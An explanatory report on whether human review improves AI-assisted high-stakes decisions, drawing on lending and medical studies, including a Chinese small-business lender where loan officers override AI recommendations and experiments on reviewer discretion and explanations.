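# Checking AI in high-stakes judgement: human review and accountability in finance and similar fields

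## What checking an AI judgement can gain and cost

Banks, hospitals, insurers and professional firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with high-stakes judgements. These are decisions made under uncertainty in which an error, such as wrongly refusing a loan or missing a tumour, can seriously harm someone. Some of the systems are statistical models that turn a record into a score. Others are large language models, which produce text such as a draft credit report or an answer to a clinical question. A common safeguard is human review, in which a person looks at the output before the organisation acts on it. Much of the evidence on whether this review improves decisions is discouraging.

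Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a $50,000 loan. The bank's AI system analyzes the bakery's accounts and some public records, estimates a 14% chance of default, and recommends refusal because the bank lends only when that chance is below 10%. Reliance means acting on an AI's output, as a loan officer would if she refused the loan because of this score. Unverified reliance means doing so without verification, which is checking the output against evidence that does not come from the AI that produced it. The officer could verify the output by comparing the revenue figure with the bakery's tax return, or by asking the court whether a lawsuit in the record is still open. Asking the system to explain its score is not verification, even if the explanation sounds sensible, because the explanation comes from the same AI.

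Suppose the court replies that the lawsuit ended last year in the bakery's favour. An officer who has that letter and still follows the score shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when available evidence contradicts it. If she approves the loan instead, her decision is an override, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. Overrides can also be mistakes. The bank hopes for complementarity, where person and AI together do better than either alone, but it can only establish that over many files.

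*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. People over-rely when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 tested novices, so their results may not apply to professionals such as loan officers or radiologists.

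### Why some unchecked decisions are more dangerous than others

How much harm can come from relying on an unchecked AI judgement depends on how soon errors show, what a check costs, who bears the loss, and whether anyone can undo the decision.

If the bank wrongly lends to the bakery, it finds out when the payments stop, perhaps eighteen months later, after the same system has scored thousands of other files. It never finds out about a wrong refusal, because it can't see whether the bakery would have repaid the loan. Bail decisions leave a similar gap, since researchers observe the outcome only for some defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang therefore had to develop new statistical tools to judge bail overrides in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

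Finding out in advance has a verification cost. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), a theory paper on who stays accountable when firms assemble work from AI services, defines this as the cost of determining whether an output is correct, complete, defensible and usable. It varies greatly within one loan file. A reviewer can check an input to the score, such as a revenue figure, against a tax return in a minute. The judgement itself, a 14% chance of default, is close to impossible to check for a single applicant, because the bakery repaying would be consistent with that estimate. The bank would need the results of many similar loans.

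The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took even a little extra effort. Making checking easier can help a good deal. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant that cites the case documents to help people check whether debt cases meet the legal requirements for a judgment against a debtor who has not responded. The assistant cut average review time per requirement by over 25% and raised accuracy by 6.0%.

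Citations can also make a check feel complete when it is not. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer benchmark questions, then showed them an AI assistant's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. When the physician had been right and the assistant wrong, physicians who saw no support for the wrong answer in the citations kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported it kept theirs in 8 of 23. The groups are small, and because the citations were not assigned at random, harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, even a genuine source is weaker evidence when the AI selected it than when the reviewer found it herself.

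A bad loan costs the bank its principal. A wrongful refusal costs the bakery far more than it costs the bank, and the officer may bear neither loss, though the check takes up her afternoon. If the bank counts only its own losses, it will review refusals less than applicants would want. Hydari and Muzaffar use the term "responsibility transferability" for the degree to which one organisation can shift responsibility for an output to another. Buying a score from a vendor does not necessarily make the vendor responsible for the bank's refusal.

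Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on when it is found. The bank can reopen a refusal next week if the bakery complains, but by next year the bakery may have lost its lease. Money the bank has paid out is harder to get back. A decision needs less checking beforehand if its errors show up while they can still be corrected.

### When review pays

A simple condition brings some of this together. Let e be the AI's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Let L be the loss per error and c the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, the average loss per case is e·L. With review, the uncorrected errors remain, the spoiled answers join them, and someone has to pay the reviewer, which gives L × [e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f] + c. Review pays when the second sum is smaller than the first:

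L × [e·d − (1 − e)·f] > c

The bracketed term is the net number of errors removed per case. If it is negative, review does harm even when it is free. Most of the AI's answers are correct in any system worth using, so f applies to many more answers than d does. People who argue for "a human in the loop" tend to focus on d.

Suppose a bank uses an AI to judge 1,000 loan files. The AI gets 50 of them (5%) wrong and 950 right, and the bank's reviewers correct 40% of the errors they see.

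| Share of correct answers spoiled (f) | Files reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All 1,000 | 20 | 28.5 | −8.5 |
| 1% | All 1,000 | 20 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| 3% | Riskiest 200, holding 30 errors | 12 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 1% | Riskiest 200, holding 30 errors | 12 | 1.7 | 10.3 |

A reviewer who wrongly changes 3% of correct answers makes the bank worse off if she reads every file, but better off if she reads only the 200 riskiest. Selective review means sending people only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong or where an error would do the most harm. Breast-screening programmes apply this principle when they assign readers by an AI risk score. The bank loses almost nothing if the more careful reviewer skips the other 800 files, because she would correct 8 errors there and create 7.8. If each error costs $10,000, her review is worth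 up to $105 a file across all 1,000 files and up to $515 a file on the riskiest 200.

However, 20 errors remain in the 800 files nobody reads, and somebody has to know which files are risky. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) presents an algorithm for organisations that don't know this at the start. It learns where the AI is unreliable as it allocates a fixed number of human checks.

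The condition assumes that all errors cost the same, but in lending a bad approval can lose the bank the principal, while a mistaken refusal loses it only the margin. If the first reviewer's 20 corrections all stop bad loans and her 28.5 new errors all refuse good ones, reading every file still reduces the bank's losses, before counting her time, as long as a bad loan costs at least 1.43 times as much as a lost good one. This calculation leaves out what a mistaken refusal costs an applicant such as the bakery.

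Review is nominal when it exists on paper but the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. This kind of review puts d near zero but does not remove c. It is at issue in disputes over health-insurance denials.

As AI improves, a reviewer can spoil fewer correct answers before she does more harm than good. With e at 5% and d at 40%, she breaks even, ignoring her wages, if she spoils 2.1% of correct answers. If e falls to 1% and d stays the same, the limit drops to 0.4%. With fewer errors to fix, the careful reviewer in the table, who still spoils 1% of correct answers, would correct 4 errors in 1,000 files and create 9.9.

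The dermatology experiment gives real values for e, d and f. Across 736 decisions, physicians with AI help corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, a clear success compared with working unaided. But the counts that Chanda and colleagues give also imply that the assistant alone was right on 644 of the 736, or 87.5%. If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the assistant, e is 12.5%, d is about 34% (they corrected 31 of its 92 errors) and f is about 10% (they overrode 67 of its 644 correct answers). This comparison supports only cautious conclusions, because the physicians gave their own answer before they saw the assistant's, and no patient was waiting. Still, the same data can support both "AI helps doctors" and "doctors make the AI worse", depending on whether the baseline is the unaided physicians or the assistant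 alone.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, compares the time spent checking AI drafts with the time lost to missed defects. It models checking as a search for a defect that may not exist. If an existing defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, and a missed one takes ten hours to unwind, checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that threshold, a worker who checks optimally lets through the same rate of defects however good the AI is. A better AI therefore saves checking time, but reducing the errors that get through requires faster checking. The model overstates the benefit of review because it omits correct answers that reviewers spoil. Before it stopped checking, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects to show with 95% confidence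 that the error rate is below the threshold.

These quantities vary between reviewers, so an average would hide the few whose overrides improve on the algorithm's decisions. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them chose their overrides no better than at random. According to the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

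### Experiments with people, AI and both

The standard summary of the older evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools 370 measured effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

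Losses occurred in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Lending and diagnosis are mostly tasks of this kind. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination showed a gain (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effects it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

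Relative skill mattered even more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to ignore the AI. This fits with the fact that a stronger AI leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

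The comparison with "the better of the two" is strict and slightly unfair to the combination, because the better one is identified only after the experiment, and partly by luck. It is still the relevant comparison for a bank that could run either process alone. Results varied a great deal between experiments. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. The 2024 average therefore mostly reflects the first arrangement, tested with AI that is now old.

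Newer systems have not changed the pattern much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 effects because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and people spot-checked 30 papers at each stage. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, the models tested are older than those in use. Dividing the labour was associated with better results, as were explanations, at least compared with people alone. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of either, and both new findings are exploratory.

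Randomised trials with doctors gave similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI second opinions, reviews three. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and had no automatic advantage over GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor did, but doctors with AI did not reliably beat the AI alone.

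How often people follow a wrong suggestion depends heavily on the setting. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, puts automation bias in its purest form at only about 7% and reports that the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent in that study, but seemed to make it more severe. Expertise evidently helps, but it does not bring the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers catch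 anywhere near 100%.

### What happens after the first few cases

A loan officer who sees the same system's recommendations every day might learn when to believe them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who answered questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, so that it was right in the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the experiment that assigned feedback at random, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had answered correctly with high confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

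Students who had learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted to the model's record. A model with a good record talked 67% of them out of their right answer, and one with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the good record and 48% for the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance, so these students had not measurably adjusted to four wrong answers in a row. Reliance tended to start high and to fall only when people saw evidence of error. Across all conditions, conversation won over 42% of students, and a bare statement of the answer 17%. A language model that argues for refusing the bakery may therefore be harder to override than a number.

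The participants were undergraduates facing a model instructed to persuade them, over five short conversations, and professionals with a reputation to lose may behave differently. The role of feedback is most likely to carry over. Jones and colleagues note that people who act on financial advice often get feedback late. An officer who never learns what became of refused applicants gets no feedback on half of her work, unless the bank re-examines a sample of closed files and tells her the result. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin, which found that scarce feedback leads people to use rules of thumb that produce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the machine.

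Over-trust is hard to detect from productivity figures. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the AI errs ten times less often than it does can save about 12 minutes of measured working time per task, but lose 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the extra defects. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI checked another's briefs against company filings. When he told the checker that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it examined 7 fewer of the 9 figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment is evidence about AI reviewers and only suggestive about human ones.

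A short pilot can therefore mislead an organisation that wants to measure d and f. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the total effect of an AI aid into the effect on someone using it for the first time and a habituation effect, which is the change that comes with repeated use. Habituation can mean growing automation bias, alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore warnings, or better calibration. They also define a skilling effect, which compares how someone performs when the aid is taken away after long use with how someone who never had it performs. They propose separating these effects with a trial in which some people always have the aid, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. Of the 274 randomised trials in their literature review, only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour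 over repeated use.

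## A small-business lender where loan officers have the final say

A lending company in Zhejiang province, China, has tried all three arrangements that these experiments compare. Loan officers decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made recommendations and loan officers have made the final decisions. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the company's 2024 records to estimate how much better or worse the officers' decisions are than the AI's recommendations.

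The company brought people back because the AI was refusing too many applicants, which held back the company's growth. A lender can usually accept a risky borrower by charging enough interest to cover the expected losses, but Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, which left the AI less room to do this. A revised version of *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company wanted to reach clients for whom soft information may matter more. Soft information is knowledge that is hard to put into data, such as a borrower's explanation of a lawsuit. Human review at this company therefore began as a way to approve more loans, nearly the opposite of its usual purpose as a safeguard.

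### From application to decision

Suppose the owner of a small food business applies for a loan through the company's app, its website or a branch. A customer officer, whose job includes bringing in applications, helps her with the form and collects her financial statements. The AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables from these statements and other data, including central-bank credit records, purchased data, personal spending and any earlier loans from the company. It then produces a report that recommends approval or refusal and, in either case, proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term.

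A loan officer reads the report and holds an online meeting with the owner and the customer officer, typically for about 30 minutes. The officers' written comments record what they learn there. One borrower had a lawsuit pending, but as the plaintiff. Another produced proof that he had settled his old cases, and a third had a son willing to help pay the interest. Proof of a settlement counts as verification, and a colleague could recheck it. The company has to rely on the officer's judgement of the son's willingness to pay, because that is much harder for anyone else to check.

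The officer then decides whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and files a report. Approval opens a line of credit, from which borrowers draw about four times on average. In the 2024 sample, the average approved loan was 161,846 yuan (roughly $22,000) at 14.5% over 25 months, while the AI had recommended an average of 126,947 yuan at 18.2% over 17 months. For 60.9% of the loans that officers approved, the AI had recommended refusal. The company hired its officers to find acceptable borrowers among those the AI turned down, so this override rate is less alarming than it would be in a system meant to catch occasional errors.

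### Putting a number on the officer's contribution

Chen and colleagues measure an officer's contribution by the "deviation in profit". This is the profit on the loan the officer made, minus the estimated profit on the AI's terms, as a percentage of the amount borrowed. Profit is the present value of everything the borrower pays, including anything the company recovers after a default, minus the amount lent. The profit on the officer's loan comes from the company's records, but the researchers have to estimate the profit on the AI's terms because the company made each loan only once.

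In an invented example, the AI recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 18%, and the officer approves 150,000 yuan at 15%. The borrower draws 120,000 yuan and repays it after a year with 18,000 yuan in interest. The method assumes that borrowing rises in proportion to the limit, so under the AI's terms she would have drawn 80,000 yuan and paid 14,400 yuan in interest. The officer's terms earned 3,600 yuan more, so the deviation in profit is 3,600/120,000, or +3.0%. For simplicity, this example ignores discounting.

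If the borrower repays only half of the principal and no interest, the company loses 60,000 yuan. The method assumes that she would also have repaid half of the AI's smaller loan, for a loss of 40,000 yuan. The deviation is then −20,000/120,000, or −16.7%. A larger loan earns some extra interest if the borrower repays it but loses more principal if she defaults.

The hardest cases are the loans that the AI would have refused. In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues calculate the AI's profit on these loans as if the company had lent on the terms the AI proposed. The officer's score on the invented loan would still be +3.0%. But the AI often proposed rates so high that these borrowers might not have accepted them, and a company that followed the AI would have lent the money to someone else. The 2026 version therefore uses the average interest rate on the previous month's loans. If that rate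 is 14.5%, the AI's interest falls to 11,600 yuan and the officer's score rises to +5.3%.

This choice changes the sign of the average result. In the 2025 version, which covers 18,490 loans, the mean deviation is −0.495% and the median is 0.020%. Officers added value on 52% of loans, and the average loan earned 13,153 yuan, 223 yuan less than the estimate for the AI. In the 2026 version, Chen and colleagues report a mean of +0.209% and a median of 0.177%. Officers added value on 57% of loans and earned 1,044 yuan more than the estimate for the AI. The officers' actual profits are identical in the two versions. None of these figures subtracts the officers' pay, the main cost of the review.

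Both averages are small compared with the variation between loans. In the 2025 version, the middle half of loans ranges from −2.9% to +3.2%. After the researchers capped the most extreme 1% at each end, the worst loan was at −27% and the best at +11%. Officers' changes to the loan amount accounted for 89% of the variation that Chen and colleagues' model could explain. The model also included changes to rate and term, and decisions to override a refusal.

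Miao Liu, an accounting researcher at Boston College, objects most strongly to the assumption about defaults. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu points out that the worst thing an officer can do is lend so much that the size of the loan causes the borrower to default. The method cannot detect this because it assumes that the AI's smaller loan would have defaulted too.

The distortion is even larger for loans that the AI would have refused. Suppose the AI had recommended refusing the borrower who repaid half. The method would assign the AI a loss of 40,000 yuan, even though it advised against the loan, and would give the officer a score of −16.7%. A company that followed the AI would have lost nothing on this borrower, so the officer's true score would be −50%, or lower if the money had earned interest elsewhere. The 2026 version's change to the interest rate does not fix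 this. The officers' average contribution could therefore be well below both published figures, depending on how many of their overrides ended in default.

### When officers add value

The more useful part of the research is about which loans officers improve. Chen and colleagues tested 13 features of a loan or of the moment when the officer approved it, adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. They group these features under three influences: soft information; agency problems, where the officer's interests differ from the company's because of personal ties or targets; and limits on what a person can take in, because a case is complex or the officer is tired.

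| Influence | Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in deviation in profit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Long written comment by the officer | 26.9% | +0.52 |
| | Comment on the business's place in its supply chain | 2.4% | +0.51 |
| | Support from the borrower's family | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| | Explanation of a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| | Referral by an existing client or an acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 |
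| Ties and targets | Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| | Rate no higher than the customer officer suggested | 17.3% | −0.93 |
| | Officer behind the usual number of approvals that day | 55.1% | −0.70 |
| | Approval between 4 and 5 pm on a Friday | 2.9% | −0.63 |
| Complexity and fatigue | Borrower already owes money to other lenders | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| | Industry in which the officer has little recent experience | 21.6% | −0.68 |
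| | Approval in the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.24 |
| | Approval in the half hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.37 |

A referral from an acquaintance is associated with better decisions, while a shared home province is associated with worse ones. The two kinds of connection could look the same in an officer's comments, since "I know where he comes from" can be either evidence or favouritism. The company also contributed to the pressure to meet targets by putting up a large screen in the officers' meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time.

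Chen and colleagues compared the three influences using Shapley values, which divide a statistical model's explanatory power among its variables. Their results table gives 33% to complexity and fatigue, 18% to ties and targets and 9% to soft information. The paper's introduction gives 38%, 14% and 10%, so the order is more reliable than the exact percentages. These are shares of what the model explains, which is only about 3% of the variation between loans. Of the 33 points for complexity and fatigue, 30 come from borrowers' debts to other lenders. The two signs of fatigue together account for little more than 1%, and neither has a clear effect once all 13 features are in the model.

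Other evidence on fatigue is stronger. *Making sense of soft information* (2018), a working paper by Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman on a credit union, found that soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy, before weekends, and around national holidays.

Debts to other lenders may not reveal anything about how the officer thinks. The 2025 version treats them as a sign of complexity, while the 2026 version treats the same variable as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better. A simpler explanation is that borrowers who already owe money elsewhere may default more often. Since officers usually lend more than the AI recommends, each default lowers the officer's score, however carefully she thought. The same scoring could make soft information look more useful than it is. A borrower with a supportive family may be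 safer to begin with, and lending more to safe borrowers raises the score. Part of the penalty for accepting the customer officer's low rate also comes from the measure itself, because a lower rate directly reduces profit.

A related test in the 2026 version assumes that borrowers draw the same amount in either case, up to the AI's limit, rather than borrowing more when the limit is higher. The harm from a shared home province and from lagging behind colleagues shrinks but remains clear. The benefit of soft information mostly fades, and the effects of three of its five signs can no longer be distinguished from zero. The evidence that ties and targets harm decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that interviews improve them.

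Both effects are concentrated in overrides. When an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, an explained lawsuit was associated with a gain of 1.07 points and a shared home province with a loss of 1.62 points. When the officer and the AI both approved, neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. A company that wanted to check its officers selectively could start with overrides where the officer and the borrower share a home province. It can find these in its own records without reading any comments.

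### Paying officers for the quality of their loans

At first the officers received a fixed salary and a bonus, and the company had no formal policy for evaluating their work. The number of loans they approved was a critical measure of performance. Approving a doubtful loan moved an officer closer to her target immediately, but the company didn't find out for months whether the borrower would pay. From 1 July 2024 the company based half of each officer's evaluation on the number of loans she approved and half on the default rate of the loans she had approved in the previous 12 months.

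The harm from personal ties fell sharply between the first and second halves of the year. A shared home province was associated with a deviation in profit 1.58 points lower in the first half and 0.40 points lower in the second, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. The loss associated with accepting the customer officer's rate fell from 1.58 to 0.59 points. Soft information also seemed to become more useful, as the gain from family support rose from 0.41 to 1.34 points.

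Some losses grew. Officers who were behind on their approvals lost 1.01 points instead of 0.55, perhaps because they still had to catch up on approvals while worrying about defaults. The loss on borrowers with debts elsewhere doubled, from 1.01 to 2.03 points, and the loss in unfamiliar industries tripled, from 0.43 to 1.34. Decisions in the busiest hours, which had been no worse than others in the first half, were now 0.65 points worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that caring about quality makes each decision more demanding. If that is right, a lender that starts to hold officers responsible for defaults should also give them fewer files, or at least fewer difficult ones in a row.

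However, this comparison covers only two half-years at one company, and no officers stayed on the old terms. By July the officers also had six more months of practice with the AI, which could have changed their behaviour regardless of pay. The researchers had to drop loans that had not yet matured, which probably removed more from the second half of the year than the first. Experiments that randomly vary reviewers' pay can better isolate its effect.

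### The applications that officers refused

The data contain only loans that officers approved, so they omit applications that the AI recommended approving but an officer refused. Officers might do the most good in these cases, by stopping loans that would have failed, or the most harm, by turning away good customers. A measure that leaves out these refusals cannot show what the company would gain or lose by removing the officers.

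There is some reason to worry about refusals. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied loan officers at a major Chinese bank and found that those with little attention to spare were more likely to reject applicants of low social and economic status without careful review.

The missing refusals also affect the comparison between kinds of loan. Officers chose which of the AI's refusals to overturn, and they wrote their comments to justify an approval. If they approve doubtful applicants only when they have heard something reassuring, the approved loans with family support will be an unusually good sample, and soft information will look more valuable than it is. Liu expects this bias. Liu also thinks the data may understate the harm from ties and targets, because the missing refusals probably come from the less lenient officers.

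Liu proposes that Chen and colleagues report how often officers refused applicants whom the AI would have approved. He would worry little if the rate were below 5%, but would want much stronger caveats if it were 20–30%. He also suggests comparing applicants just above and just below the AI's approval threshold. These applicants have nearly the same estimated risk but received opposite recommendations, so the comparison would show more clearly whether soft information predicts when officers should depart from the AI.

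### People and machines at other lenders

Studies that assign applications at random avoid the problem that officers choose their own cases. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human and machine underwriting, the decision on a loan and its terms, across 140,000 randomly assigned car loan applications. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often. According to the abstract of the published version (2024), people and machines did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. People did much worse as loans became riskier and more complex, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider at underwriting thresholds where agency conflicts were likely. This lends some support to the view that complexity and incentives were problems for the officers in Zhejiang.

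Liu's earlier research helps explain why people do worse than models. Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2022, examined more than 30,000 loans from a large Chinese small-business lender. The company had no algorithm for rating borrowers and assigned borrowers to officers at random. Since the interest rate was fixed, the officers mainly decided how much to lend. Liu trained a model to predict repayment from the data the officers had on file, then reassigned each month's loan sizes so that safer borrowers received the larger loans. He estimated that this would raise profit by at least 38% on loans not used to train the model, without lending more money. Using the model, he identified 147 variables that strongly predicted repayment, while individual officers used between 25 and 56.

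The officers still had information that the model lacked. Liu trained another model to imitate each officer's use of the recorded data and treated the rest of her decision as soft information. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile of this remainder was associated with a 1.5% higher profit rate. Officers also overreacted to alarming figures in the accounts, such as a sharp drop in cash flow, and lent these borrowers too little, but the same figures prompted them to seek out more soft information. Liu's results suggest leaving the recorded data to the model and having officers spend their time on questions that arise from the data but can't be answered with it. The interview in Zhejiang comes close to this, except that the officer can also overrule the model on everything else.

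In a 2020 field experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, Costello, Down and Mehta tested people working with a machine's recommendations, which neither Liu nor Jansen and colleagues did. The experiment involved trade credit, where a supplier lets a customer pay later. All the lenders received recommendations from an automated system, and half also received extra discretion to depart from them. Lenders with the extra discretion saw a greater reduction in credit risk, especially for private clients without social media accounts, about whom the system presumably knew less. This is better evidence than the Zhejiang records that people can improve on a machine's recommendation, although trade credit is short-term and carries no explicit interest rate.

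*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026), a study of the American peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, also reports that human review adds to an algorithm's assessment of risk. It compared borrowers with identical observable credit profiles between 2007 and 2020, some of whom had gone through verification after an algorithm set their interest rate. Verified borrowers paid significantly higher rates, and the increases helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Woo and colleagues conclude that human reviewers interpret the same information differently and detect risk that the algorithm misses, though the reviewers may also be raising rates out of caution.

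The conclusion depends heavily on their statement that LendingClub chose a subset of borrowers for verification at random. LendingClub's *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* reports that since 2008 the company has verified income or its source on 69.6% of the loans it issued. Random selection is only one of four grounds it lists, along with information in the applicant's credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual details such as a high income for the stated job, and suspected fraud. If two borrowers had the same credit profile but only one claimed an implausible salary, that borrower would be more likely to face verification and to default, whether or not the reviewer had any special insight.

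LendingClub's verification also brings in new evidence. Applicants may have to send payslips or tax records, and the company sometimes checks income electronically through another firm, which may not need a human reviewer. When a payslip doesn't match the income on an application, that mismatch may do more to predict default than the reviewer's judgement does.

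## Experiments on what loan reviewers are shown and paid for

A lender that uses people to review a machine's loan recommendations must decide how far reviewers may depart from them, what reviewers see before they decide, and what it pays them for. Researchers can test these choices one at a time in experiments, which they could not do with the records from Zhejiang.

### Room to depart from the recommendation

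In the trade-credit experiment, the extra discretion was a slider on a screen. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that pools payment records from suppliers and assesses the risk of their customers. A neural network, a type of machine-learning model, predicts whether a customer will pay on time and turns the prediction into a score from 0 to 100. To recommend a credit line, Credit2B works out how much credit the customer could have with a perfect score, then reduces that amount according to the actual score.

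Before the experiment, some suppliers required their staff to follow this figure strictly, and others let them depart from it slightly without a senior manager's approval. When Credit2B surveyed its users, one said the scores were excellent for well-established companies but fell short for some others.

The researchers randomly gave the slider to about half of 428 suppliers. It started at the recommended line, and staff could move it towards "conservative" or "aggressive" if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment. The slider appeared on 30 November 2018, and the researchers compared lending before and after that date, up to February 2019.

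The gap between what suppliers lent and what the machine recommended grew 18% more in the group with the slider. These suppliers moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts.

Their portfolios also improved more than the other group's, both in how promptly customers paid and in customers' later credit scores. The payment record is the better evidence because the later scores presumably came from the same machine that the suppliers had been correcting. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public accounts or social media presence. The two groups did about equally well with all other customers.

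When suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider made their credit risk worse but brought in more sales orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were weighing sales against risk, while the model predicted only late payment. An officer who moves the slider up may disagree with the model's prediction because she knows the customer is safer than the score implies, or she may agree with it but accept the risk to win the customer's business.

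The experiment covered just three months, so it can't show how portfolios perform in the long run. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Reasons that help reviewers find mistakes

The slider let people use what they already knew about a customer. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) examined whether people can also learn from an algorithm's reasoning when to disagree with it. In the field experiment, evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm under four conditions: they had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw or did not see the signals behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone (complementarity), although the size of the gain varied between conditions.

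Lu explained how this happened in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right. The gain came from fairly few cases where evaluators corrected its errors, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons did not substantially change how often they disagreed with it, but it made their overrides more selective, and they corrected more errors without overriding many more correct answers.

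The most useful overrides came when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, the bank's system might recommend refusing the bakery and list a sharp fall in revenue and a sharp rise in card sales among its main signals. Both could be true, but one may be a data error, and the officer can check the revenue figure against the tax return. The explanation takes little time to read and gives her a reason to check this file rather than another, though it does not verify the score.

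Wang and colleagues found that evaluators whose way of making decisions differed from the algorithm's disagreed with it more but did not get better results. Lu reports that the good overrides mostly reduced wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports similar results from a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators did significantly better when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. A summary on Lu's website, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports that this combination led to fewer defaults than the machine alone and narrowed gender gaps. The design is so similar that the data may come from the same experiment, so these results should not count as independent confirmation.

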